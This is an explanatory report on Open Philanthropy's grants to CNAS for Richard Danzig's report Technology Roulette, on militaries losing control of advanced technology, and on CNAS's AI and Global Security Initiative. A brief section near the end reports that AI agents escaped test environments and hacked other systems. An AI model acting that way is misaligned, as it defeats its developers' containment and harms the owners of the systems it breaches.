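# Open Philanthropy's 2017 Grant to the Center for a New American Security, and the Center's AI and Global Security Initiative

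## What Open Philanthropy Granted in 2017 and 2018, and Why

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking organization, backed a $260,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on US national security. The money was for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who was writing and speaking about the risks of advanced technology. A renewal of $400,352 followed in September 2018, bringing the total for Danzig's work to $660,352.

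On July 25, 2017, CNAS announced an Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative under the defense analyst Paul Scharre. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was not for this Initiative. Both grant pages name Danzig, and neither mentions Scharre or the Initiative. The grant and the Initiative are easy to connect because their dates are close and Open Philanthropy later became a large funder of AI policy work at CNAS.

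### Who recommends and who pays

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and began operating independently in 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Open Philanthropy's staff look into possible grants and publish short explanations of the ones they back, but the money usually comes from another funder, so the pages describe the grants as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy. According to the OECD's *Good Ventures Foundation*, Good Ventures has no full-time staff and distributes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Good Ventures also keeps its own public record of many of these grants. Its *CNAS* entry for August 2017 lists the same $260,000 and gives the purpose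 as "an outreach project on catastrophic risks led by Richard Danzig."

CNAS is a nonprofit founded in 2007 and funded by contributions. Its supporters' page for the year to September 2024 lists foundations, weapons makers, technology companies and several governments. CNAS states on the same page that it keeps sole editorial control over its publications and takes no institutional positions on policy, so a CNAS report represents only its author's views.

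### The August 2017 grant

According to Open Philanthropy, the grant would allow Danzig to revise and publish a draft manuscript with guidance for the US government on potential risks from advanced technology, in areas such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. He would also host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. The $260,000 therefore mostly paid for finishing and spreading an argument that Danzig had already largely worked out. The manuscript became *Technology Roulette*, a report on how to manage the risk of losing control of advanced technologies.

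Helen Toner was the grant investigator, the staff member who examined the proposal and made the case for it. Open Philanthropy said it made the grant mainly because of its "broad alignment" with Danzig's concerns and suggestions. In particular, its staff shared his belief that the national security community should spend more time on emergent risks, on accidents from increasingly sophisticated technology, and on how to respond to both. Open Philanthropy also thought Danzig was a particularly good person to bring this message to the national security community, given his experience there.

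The rationale is candid but thin. A funder's agreement with an author is not evidence that the author is right, and the writeup offers no argument for their shared belief that defense officials think too little about accidents. Danzig's standing is a stronger reason. Outreach works only if the audience listens, and a former service secretary could get a hearing from admirals and intelligence chiefs that a San Francisco philanthropy with no history in the Pentagon could hardly have won on its own.

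Open Philanthropy filed the grant under global catastrophic risks, its heading for threats that could severely harm people around the world. It later filed its grants for AI work at CNAS under a separate focus area, potential risks from advanced AI. The choice for this grant suits the manuscript, since AI is one of several technologies in the page's description of it.

The page has no budget, so readers can't tell how much went to Danzig's time, the workshop and CNAS's overheads. It mentions no doubts about the project and gives no measure of success, such as a target for readers or briefings, a change in policy or procurement that would count as a good result, or a forecast that someone could check later.

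### The September 2018 renewal

The renewal, which Claire Zabel investigated, was 54 percent larger than the original grant. On its *Center for a New American Security* page for September 2018, Open Philanthropy calls the grant a "renewal and expansion" and says the first one allowed Danzig to produce *Technology Roulette*. Danzig planned to use the new money to keep sharing the report's ideas with US officials and to take those ideas to national security leaders abroad.

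The foreign audience is the real novelty here. The 2017 plan was directed wholly at Americans in uniform or in intelligence work.

Open Philanthropy gave no new reasons for the renewal. The decision to renew suggests that its staff were pleased with the report, but they did not write what they thought of it or whether the workshop and speeches had taken place. Both pages carry a notice that the grant investigator reviewed the text but did not write it, and that CNAS staff reviewed it before publication, so the pages are best read as agreed public statements. Any franker assessment by Toner or Zabel would have stayed inside Open Philanthropy.

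### Open Philanthropy's own list of AI governance grants

The best evidence on whether Open Philanthropy made any other grant to CNAS in these years is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a post by Open Philanthropy staff member Luke Muehlhauser. The post refers to Joe Biden as "President-Elect", so it dates from between November 2020 and January 2021. In a footnote, Muehlhauser listed every grant Open Philanthropy had made by then at least partly in the hope of influencing AI governance. He used the term broadly, to cover the norms, laws, policies and institutions, in companies as well as governments, that will shape how AI affects society.

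The list has 37 entries, 13 of them from 2017 and 2018. CNAS appears twice in those two years, first as "CNAS, for Danzig (2017)" and then as that grant's 2018 renewal. Scharre's name first appears in 2020, with two grants.

Beside each entry Muehlhauser roughly estimated how much of the grant had supported AI governance, using three bands of under 35 percent, 35 to 90 percent, and over 90 percent. He put both Danzig grants in the top band. That seems high given the 2017 page, which describes a manuscript covering AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity and files the grant under catastrophic risks in general. Perhaps the work shifted toward AI as it went on, or perhaps the classification was coarse. Muehlhauser warned that the figures "are just guesses" and played no official part in budgeting. He was also not the investigator for either grant. The rating reflects how a colleague thought of the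 grants two or three years later, so it shouldn't be used to judge how much of the manuscript Danzig devoted to AI.

A grant to set up or run an AI and security program at CNAS would certainly have belonged on Muehlhauser's list, which included even grants of which less than a third went to AI governance. The absence of such an entry is good evidence that Open Philanthropy recommended no separate grant for the Initiative in 2017 or 2018. It is weaker evidence about how CNAS used money internally, because a think tank's programs share offices, editors and events staff, and an entry that reads "for Danzig" doesn't specify how the center allocated those shared costs. The list also covers only what Open Philanthropy recommended, so it would omit any gifts that Open Philanthropy's donors made by another route. It would also omit other funders' grants, such as one for a project on AI and international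 security that Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* page records for September 2018.

Tax filings are of limited help, partly because two legal entities used the Good Ventures name. One was a supporting organization of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that manages donors' funds. Siviq's *Good Ventures* profile reproduces that entity's return for 2017, which does not list CNAS as a grantee. But $172 million of the $187 million it gave away that year went to the community foundation, for grantmaking by an "Open Philanthropy Project Fund". A grant to CNAS could have come from that fund without appearing in the return.

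The other entity was a private foundation, the Good Ventures Foundation. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summary lists disbursements of about $39 million in the year to June 2018, when the first Danzig grant was made, and about $106 million in the following year, when it was renewed. These totals aren't broken down by recipient, so they don't show which entity paid for Danzig's work.

By the 2020s, it is clear that the Good Ventures Foundation paid CNAS on Open Philanthropy's advice. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* profile, drawn from tax filings, lists Good Ventures payments to CNAS of $1,533,869 in 2023 and $1,918,660 in 2024 for "AI policy and governance". In its supporters' list for the year to September 2024, however, CNAS credited Open Philanthropy among donors of $500,000 or more and did not mention Good Ventures. Anyone who searches one set of records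 for the name used in the other will therefore find nothing. The CNAS list also groups gifts by size without stating their purpose, so it can confirm that a donor gave but cannot link the gift to Danzig, Scharre or anyone else.

### Sign uncertainty and hits-based giving

Muehlhauser's post is also the fullest public account of how Open Philanthropy chose grants of this kind. But it appeared more than three years after the first Danzig grant and explains a general approach, not particular decisions, so it is only indirect evidence of Toner and Zabel's reasoning.

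Muehlhauser described the aim as improving the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", by which he meant software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. But nobody knows which intermediate goals would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare. In such cases a funder is unsure whether it can reach the goal and whether reaching it would do good or harm. Muehlhauser called the second doubt "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative.

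A worked example in Open Philanthropy's footnotes shows why this matters so much. Take a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now suppose that the chance of a large benefit is still 40 percent, but that 20 of the 60 points that stood for "nothing" turn out to stand for a harm of the same size:

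0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

The grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value is halved. If another 20 percentage points move from "nothing" to "harm", the expected value falls to zero, even though the chance of success has not changed. Muehlhauser wrote that sign uncertainty often pushed a goal below the benefit per dollar that Open Philanthropy required, and that he had encountered it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical AI alignment research.

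Open Philanthropy was more tolerant of failure that merely wasted the money. Like a venture capital investor, it accepts that many of its grants will come to nothing so long as a few succeed on a very large scale, an approach it calls "hits-based giving". In the example, a 60 percent chance of no effect is acceptable.

The Danzig grants fit this pattern fairly well, although Muehlhauser did not make the case for them in these terms. A report and speeches urging officials to take accidents seriously may well have no effect, because officials hear many speeches, but they seem unlikely to make things much worse. Talk of powerful and dangerous technologies could make a military want them more, but this seems less plausible than the scenarios involving regulation or faster progress.

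The post opens with a hit of this type. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. The task force produced a report on the Soviet arsenal by Ash Carter and others, and the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced the legislation, drafted in part by Carter, that became the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. The 2017 grant relies on roughly the same method, in which a foundation pays for a report, a credible expert presents it to people in power, and policy changes. Muehlhauser cautioned that he was not comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for arms control, and he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything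 as consequential.

Muehlhauser listed Danzig's 2018 report among work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome. The report and a 2019 piece by Scharre were among his examples of writing on how to manage AI competition so as to reduce the risk of catastrophic accidents. He added in a footnote that each item had presumably helped "by only a very small amount", and that there was typically some doubt about whether its effect was positive. This is the closest thing to a published assessment of the 2017 grant, and it comes from the organization that recommended the grant. Muehlhauser cited no official who had changed a decision after reading the report.

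### Later grants to CNAS

Open Philanthropy kept funding CNAS after the Danzig grants, and from 2020 it did so explicitly for AI. The table lists its published grants to the center for work on AI and technological risk through 2022. It leaves out a $250,000 grant for a report on the lessons of COVID-19.

| Purpose | Amount | Filed under |
|---|---|---|
| Danzig's work on technological risk, August 2017 | $260,000 | Global catastrophic risks |
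| Renewal of the Danzig grant, September 2018 | $400,352 | Global catastrophic risks |
| Planning grant for possible AI governance projects | $24,350 | Risks from advanced AI |
| Scharre's projects on AI and security, October 2020 | $116,744 | Risks from advanced AI |
| Working group on military AI, over 18 months | $101,187 | Risks from advanced AI |
| AI policy and governance, over three years from July 2022 | $5,149,398 | Risks from advanced AI |
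| **Total** | **$6,052,031** | |

Muehlhauser investigated both the planning grant and the October 2020 grant. The latter was to support Scharre's work, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* page. These are probably the two Scharre grants on Muehlhauser's list. The working group was to bring together technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Open Philanthropy said they would look into confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that states can take to avoid miscalculation and conflict.

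Open Philanthropy first published the 2022 grant as $4,816,710. A change in April 2024 added $332,688, according to Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* entry for July 2022. Including that increase, the grant makes up 85 percent of the total in the table, and the Danzig grants make up about 11 percent. The other five grants total $902,633, of which 73 percent was for Danzig.

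## Technology Roulette, the Report Produced with the 2017 Grant

On May 30, 2018, CNAS published the manuscript that Danzig had finished with the 2017 grant as *Technology Roulette: Managing Loss of Control as Many Militaries Pursue Technological Superiority*. Its central prediction, stated in the executive summary, is that America's national security establishment will lose control of its own technologies "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". By loss of control, Danzig meant that the people who build or field a technology fail to govern its effects, whether because of an accident, an unforeseen interaction or an adversary's sabotage. He argued that being ahead of every rival does not protect a country from this.

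### Danzig's standing

Danzig had worked inside the institution he was warning. A lawyer by training, he worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1977 to 1981, became under secretary of the Navy in 1993, and served as secretary from November 1998 to January 2001. He later advised Barack Obama's first presidential campaign on national security. According to the University of Oxford's notice for a seminar on *Technology Roulette*, his main recent work has been consulting for US intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. He has also chaired the board of CNAS, which published the report, so CNAS was not a disinterested judge of it.

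He had made a similar argument about computers in an earlier report, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, that report argued that the features that make digital systems powerful also make their users less secure. Concentrating data in one place, for example, is more efficient but lets a single successful attacker steal or corrupt more of it. *Technology Roulette* extends this reasoning to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems.

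### Why superiority is not the same as security

Danzig accepted that the United States should seek technological superiority, largely because superior forces deter attack. But deterrence works by influencing intentions, so it can persuade a government not to start a war it expects to lose but cannot prevent a coding error or a leak from a laboratory.

He expected such failures because the new technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Complexity gives a system more ways to fail, and opacity makes faults harder to find beforehand. Operators have little experience with novel systems. When systems interact, a fault in one can spread to another, or two systems that each work properly can produce an effect neither designer intended.

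Military use also makes testing harder. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), Danzig pointed out that companies can test self-driving cars on real roads, but no military can fully rehearse what an enemy will do. A military AI system will therefore meet some tactics for the first time in battle. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report on autonomous weapons, describes the same problem in machine-learning terms: a targeting algorithm trained in one environment can give confident but wrong answers in another, with no warning to its operators.

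The danger grows as more militaries adopt the same technologies. Danzig held that rivals almost always copy an innovation soon after it appears, and that many of them will have lower safety standards and less money to spend on safety. Suppose, for illustration, that each military using a technology has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, independently of the others. If one military uses it, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If ten use it, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. This calculation leaves out the additional risk of accidents caused by different militaries' systems reacting to one another.

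Danzig concluded that progress toward superiority should be expected to raise the risk of losing control, so a military that counts only the gain from deterrence is leaving out a real risk. Superiority could still make a country safer overall, because the gain from deterrence could outweigh the harm from more accidents. Danzig conceded that nobody can reliably estimate the added risk, so his argument doesn't show whether any particular weapon would make a country safer overall.

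### The mobilization of 1914

According to Breaking Defense, Danzig's example of a technological system that escaped its operators' control was the start of the First World War. The great powers of 1914 had railroads, telegraphs, quick-firing artillery, machine guns and large bureaucracies for calling up reserves, and nobody had ever used them together on such a scale. Because a country could now deploy a huge army before its enemy was ready, each government felt pressure to move first.

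Germany's war plans were too intricate to rewrite quickly. When the Kaiser asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, his generals told him that the change would throw the army into chaos and ensure defeat. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the Kaiser had full authority to decide, but he had no usable alternative and no way to check whether his generals were right that none existed.

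The case is limited evidence, since governments in 1914 also had political reasons to fight. But cyber weapons create a similar pressure to move first today, because attackers build them around particular flaws in an enemy's software. If the enemy begins to repair those flaws, the attacker must use the weapon soon or lose it.

### Keeping a human in the loop

Militaries often answer worries about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Danzig judged that keeping humans in the loop offers "little and declining benefit".

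His main reason is that the human usually depends on the machine for information. Missile defenders see an incoming missile only on a screen, where computers have combined data from radar, satellites and other sensors. Breaking Defense gave the example of a cybersecurity system that wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the US power grid. An official would still decide whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. Time is also short, so a soldier under fire may not be able to double-check whether the men on the screen are carrying rocket launchers or pipes.

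The same article, drawing on Danzig's work and other sources, describes a real case involving the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British jet as hostile. The human operator did not override the decision in time, and the missile killed both crew members. The US Army then ordered its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood a later order and accidentally switched it back on, which led to the death of a US Navy pilot. Weak human supervision of a machine led to the first two deaths, and human error then undermined the Army's attempt to fix the problem by giving people more control.

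The handover from machine to human can also be the weak point, as it was on Air France flight 447. A minor sensor fault made the autopilot hand control back to the crew. The junior pilot apparently panicked and pulled up until the plane stalled, which the normal computerized protections would have prevented. All 228 people on board died. A rule that a human must have the final say would not have helped.

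Danzig's skepticism has since become common. NTI (2025), a report on nuclear security that drew on interviews with 32 experts, grew out of a concern that a human in the loop of nuclear command may be "necessary but insufficient". The strategy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favors bringing AI into military command, yet warns that human approval could become a reflexive click of "accept". ARI likewise concluded that on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions, partly because people tend to trust automated advice. These are expert judgments, not experimental results, and NTI's wording is more careful than Danzig's because it allows that human control may be worth keeping even if it is too weak to rely on.

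### The recommendations

According to CNAS's launch notice, *Technology Roulette* (2018) makes five recommendations. Danzig's executive summary describes his proposals more broadly, and the *Breaking Defense* interview adds some practical detail. The table sorts the main proposals by whether the United States could carry them out alone.

| Proposal | Needs rivals' cooperation? | Source |
|---|---|---|
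| Plan for accidents, emergent effects and sabotage as well as attacks | No | CNAS |
| Design systems to limit the damage from failure and recover from it | No | CNAS |
| Build in off switches and use outside "red teams" to look for faults | No | Breaking Defense |
| Set up agreed reporting systems and common contingency plans | Yes | CNAS |
| Pursue shared controls, norms and treaties | Yes | CNAS |

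Danzig particularly emphasized the design stage. He wrote that the insecurity of today's computer networks shows how hard it is to restore control after people have come to depend on a technology. His model was the set of protections around nuclear weapons, which range from physical locks to arms control. A 1961 accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina, shows the value of physical protections. Two nuclear bombs fell, and by then no human in the loop could have intervened. Declassified reports published by the National Security Archive confirm an earlier finding that a single control switch, set to "safe", prevented a major catastrophe.

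The most practical tool in the report is a checklist that Danzig reproduced from IARPA, the agency that funds speculative research for US intelligence. Before starting new programs, its director, Jason Matheny, used the checklist to consider how long a major rival would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and how long a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s would need. He also considered whether the United States would regret the invention if someone stole it, whether any first-mover advantage would outlast a competitor's arrival, and how foreign spies might misread the program. Other questions were whether defenses could come first and whether designers could make the technology harder to copy. Honest answers could occasionally lead an agency to abandon a project. Danzig's own advice on planning and design does not go that far.

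Danzig acknowledged that the proposals that need rivals' cooperation are the hardest, but his argument depends on them. In the example of ten militaries, if one made its systems perfectly safe, the ten-year risk would fall only from about 63 percent to 60 percent. An engineered pathogen or computer virus released by accident in one country could harm all the others.

Danzig again drew his precedent for cooperation from nuclear weapons. The world has nine nuclear powers rather than the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s, and rivals have hotlines and inspections. But he also said that nuclear weapons were easier to control because they cannot think, copy themselves or alter their own code. That difference weakens the precedent, since missiles are far easier for inspectors to count than copies of a program.

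Governments have taken some steps of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a political declaration on responsible military AI, which sixty countries have endorsed, and a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. In the second case, two rivals cooperated to reduce a shared risk, as Danzig had urged, but they chose human control, the safeguard he trusted least.

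### Would caution hand the advantage to a rival?

Many American strategists in 2018 worried about moving too slowly. In August of that year the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan circle of former officials and scholars, met to discuss emerging technology. *Technology and National Security* (Bitounis and Price, 2019) collects the resulting essays. In the introduction, Joseph Nye, Condoleezza Rice and Nicholas Burns call for faster procurement and closer ties with Silicon Valley, and report that some participants wanted large numbers of cheap drones "as autonomous as possible". They quote General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that the United States would lose its military advantage within a few years if it did not change course. If he is right, spending extra months on safety tests may give China time to catch up.

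Danzig answers first that he was not asking the United States to stop. He endorsed superiority as a goal, and most of his proposals concern how to build and prepare for new systems. His second answer is that a lead seldom lasts. The atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft all spread beyond their inventors, so planners should assume that rivals will steal or copy new technologies too. Nye, Rice and Burns also wrote that whatever the United States develops will eventually be available to everyone, but they took this as a reason for urgency rather than for the care Danzig urged.

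His reply is persuasive against reckless speed but incomplete. Better design and testing take time and money, and Danzig did not show how much of either a military could spend before it fell behind. Even a short lead can matter a great deal if a war breaks out during it. His case is strongest where haste produces weapons that don't work, because an army gains little by fielding an unreliable system first. A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs made this point about AI, arguing that the real danger was a perceived race that led every country to deploy unsafe systems, rather than falling behind. The Initiative's 2018 reports contain a similar warning.

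In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) extended the dispute to a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that the assumptions behind such a race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. Those who want to race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman replied that this could happen only if the system's abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and that the risk of losing control is, in theory, highest during such growth. They added that a system able to defeat a superpower's military would be just as dangerous to the state that built it.

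They described the situation as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race, so a reliable way to verify restraint could end the race. This is a stronger answer than Danzig's, but it covers only technologies that really would be decisive. A government may well prefer to be ahead when the technology is an ordinary improvement in drones or targeting.

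### The AI agents that escaped testing in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. This fits Danzig's idea of loss of control quite well, because capable developers failed to contain something they had built and the effects reached other people's computers.

The comparison fails in other respects. The developers were companies, not militaries, so the incidents are not evidence of how rival armed forces behave. The agents escaped during testing, whereas Danzig was most worried about failures in systems that a military already depended on. The companies also disclosed what had happened, but a military that lost control of a secret program would have strong reasons to keep quiet, which is why Danzig wanted rivals to agree on reporting systems in advance.

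### Reception and outreach

Researchers quickly began using the report. Zwetsloot's July 2018 syllabus, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, lists it among nine opening readings for newcomers to the field. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also cites it. The Oxford notice says the *Washington Post* called Danzig's most recent paper "brilliant", though the notice is an event announcement and quotes only that word. The citations show that people working on AI risk found the report useful, but they are little evidence of how it was received by the officers and officials for whom Danzig wrote it.

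Little is public about the talks and briefings that the two grants were meant to support. Scharre, the director of CNAS's technology program, hosted the center's launch event on June 4, 2018. Danzig appeared there with General James Cartwright, a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and officials from IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Danzig also discussed the report at Oxford with Allan Dafoe, who directed the university's Center for the Governance of AI, and two other scholars. After the renewal, he appeared on a podcast about online weapons, which CNAS (2019) publicized that July.

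The launch drew the kind of audience Open Philanthropy had hoped to reach. The Oxford seminar presented the argument abroad, but to academics rather than security leaders. Neither event notice lists a funder, so it isn't clear whether the grants paid for either event. The workshop and the roughly four speeches to military and intelligence officials are even harder to trace, perhaps because officials often hear such briefings in private.

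## The AI and Global Security Initiative and Its People

CNAS put Paul Scharre in charge of a new research program on AI about ten months before he hosted the launch of *Technology Roulette*. The press release of July 25, 2017, Urwitz's *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative*, listed three subjects for the program: the character of conflict, shifts in power, and the elements of power. CNAS used "elements of power" to mean the resources that make a country strong. Coal, steel and then oil were such resources in earlier industrial revolutions, and CNAS's researchers thought data, computing resources and skilled people might play the same role in an economy built on AI.

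Urwitz promised articles, reports and briefings, as well as a large all-day conference that fall. He named no funder.

### The November 2017 summit

The conference took place in Washington on November 1. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017), the main speaker was Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and head of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. Dario Amodei spoke about AI safety and cybersecurity, and Jack Clark about policy. Both worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. Other speakers came from universities, the Army Research Laboratory and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

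Schmidt said the Pentagon was falling behind in AI. He called catching up the most important of his board's recommendations, as Garamone (2017) reported for the Defense Department in *America in Danger of Losing Lead in AI, Innovation Board Chair Says*. He used computer vision as an example, because a machine can watch a monotonous scene for a long time and alert a person when something unusual happens.

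Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, spoke at the summit. In *dont be evil dont be brittle*, Bryson (2018) wrote that the most disturbing thing she heard at any AI policy meeting in 2017 came from this summit. She objected to the idea of replacing large numbers of military observers with an algorithm. She asked Schmidt whether a single vision system might become a single point of failure, since an enemy could hack it, whereas thousands of soldiers would presumably blow the whistle if something strange happened. She also recalled a US general insisting that people are erratic and unreliable and that the military needs fewer of them.

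Bryson's argument is consistent with Danzig's low opinion of the human in the loop. Danzig doubted the value of one operator who sees only what the machine displays, whereas Bryson was defending many people who see things for themselves.

Bryson also complained that speakers at a "global" summit showed no awareness of countries other than the United States and China, and treated China as an abstract competitor. This is one participant's recollection, and the program did include a UN official. But CNAS ended its own description of the event by urging the United States to "stay ahead of competitors", which suggests that she understood the event's purpose.

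### The researchers

Before joining CNAS, Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, according to CNAS's *Paul Scharre*. The directive, issued in 2012, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve every strike. Before working at the Pentagon, Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the Army Rangers and served in Iraq and Afghanistan.

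Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at CNAS, had just finished a 132-page study of AI and national security with Taniel Chan. Harvard's Belfer Center published it in July 2017. Allen and Chan wrote it for Jason Matheny, the IARPA director whose checklist Danzig later reproduced. They mainly argued that AI could affect war and international relations as much as nuclear weapons had.

In the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, Allen and Chan reached their recommendations by comparing AI with four earlier technologies: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. From these cases they drew three goals for US policy, which were to preserve American technological leadership, support peaceful and commercial use, and mitigate catastrophic risk. The comparison helps show how governments have managed powerful technologies, but it is weaker evidence that AI will be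 one of them, because they chose cases that had already proved transformative. The goals can also conflict, since a government rushing to preserve its lead may skimp on safety, which also worried Danzig.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, brought academic research on how militaries adopt new technologies. Elsa Kania read Chinese, and in a report published four weeks after the summit, she used open Chinese-language documents to explain how China's military planned to use AI (Kania, 2017). Kara Frederick, who had worked on counterterrorism at Facebook and in the Defense Department, co-wrote one of the Initiative's 2018 reports.

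Two of the five later made policy at the Pentagon. Allen worked at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center from 2019 to 2022, ending as director of strategy and policy. Horowitz became director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in 2022 and a deputy assistant secretary of defense in 2024, and left in January 2025. The Pentagon issued a revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, while Horowitz ran the policy office. Careers like these give a think tank influence that report downloads don't measure, but they don't show that either man carried a particular CNAS recommendation into government.

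### The Task Force on AI and National Security

On March 15, 2018, CNAS added a panel of outside experts. Its chairs were Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense until the previous year, and Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Scharre was executive director and Horowitz research director, with Allen and Kania on the research team. The announcement, CNAS (2018), lists 14 other members, including academics, executives from Cisco and the weapons maker BAE Systems, the head of the Partnership on AI, and Shivon Zilis of Neuralink and OpenAI.

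CNAS described the Task Force as part of the Initiative. The Initiative's researchers wrote the reports, and the Task Force gave them advice and access to senior people in government and industry. At the press briefing, recorded in CNAS's *Transcript* (2018), Work said the members would spend 18 months on what AI meant for national security. He compared its importance to that of the space race and favored a national AI agency. Scharre wanted the government to have the contracts and staff it needed to use American companies' technology. He also wanted it to prepare for malicious uses of AI and to make its own systems safe and lawful.

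Moore said it was central that AI systems leave "ultimate decision authority" with people. Work likewise said the United States was trying to keep humans in the loop, but added that some competitors might not. Eleven weeks later, CNAS published Danzig's argument against relying on humans in the loop as a safeguard. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so it could publish both views, but a Pentagon official who consulted the center that spring would have received conflicting advice on a basic question.

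In June 2018 Work introduced the Initiative's primer on AI as the starting point for the Task Force's discussions. In December 2019 CNAS published *The American AI Century*, a proposed national strategy with a foreword by Work. At the launch event in January 2020, Scharre called it the project's sixth report on AI and thanked the Task Force members for contributing, according to CNAS's *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event* (2020). Their contributions don't necessarily mean that they endorsed the strategy.

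Moore left Carnegie Mellon to run AI at Google Cloud. Sarah Sewall later became co-chair with Work. She was an executive at IQT, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

### The AI and International Stability Project

The Stability Project was closer to Danzig's concerns. Its premise, according to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Stability Project*, was that rushing to use AI for security could destabilize relations between countries or start a "race to the bottom" on safety. CNAS planned two years of workshops and commissioned papers to bring together academics, businesspeople and officials who rarely met.

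The papers covered fairly specific dangers. One examined machine learning in nuclear communications, where deterrence depends on each side's perception of the other. Another looked at how adversaries might fool military AI systems with deceptive inputs. A third used OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 to argue that AI researchers need norms about what to publish. Horowitz and Scharre also wrote a report for the project on confidence-building measures that rivals might accept because they all want to avoid an accidental war.

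The project and the Initiative are loosely related. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the Initiative's page, describes the Initiative as "informed by" both the Task Force and the Stability Project. CNAS also lists several publications, including *The American AI Century*, under both the Initiative and the project, so the listing doesn't show which budget paid for each report.

### Who paid

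| Activity | Funding on record |
|---|---|
| Initiative, July 2017 | No funder named |
| Summit, November 2017 | Event sponsors: SparkCognition, Unisys, Morgan Stanley and CSRA |
| Task Force, March 2018 | SparkCognition described as a partner, with no mention of payment |
| Three reports, June and July 2018 | No funder named in the web versions |
| Stability Project | A grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York |

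The Initiative's original funder is therefore unclear. The summit's sponsors supported a one-day event, which doesn't show that they paid researchers for a year. The Stability Project's grant came too late to be the original funding. Carnegie Corporation dates it September 13, 2018, seven weeks after the last of the three reports came out, and CNAS says it covered only part of the cost of the project's commissioned papers. An earlier Carnegie grant to CNAS, for 24 months from September 2015, overlapped with the Initiative's launch, but it was for a study of disruptive technologies and stability between the United States and Russia.

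Open Philanthropy's published grants from these years don't show how the Initiative was first funded either, since they were for Danzig's work. CNAS may have started it with unrestricted donations, as think tanks often do, but this is a guess that its annual donor lists can't confirm or rule out.

### Criticism of CNAS's donors

The gap matters because critics have long argued that CNAS's donors have a stake in its advice. In February 2021, Brett Heinz and Erica Jung of the Revolving Door Project, which investigates conflicts of interest in government, reported that CNAS had made several recommendations that would directly benefit its donors, including military contractors (*New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"*, Revolving Door Project, 2021). Heinz added in *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (Responsible Statecraft, 2021) that CNAS was not always open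 about the funding behind its positions. He counted at least 16 former CNAS affiliates in the new Biden administration, which made these concerns more pressing.

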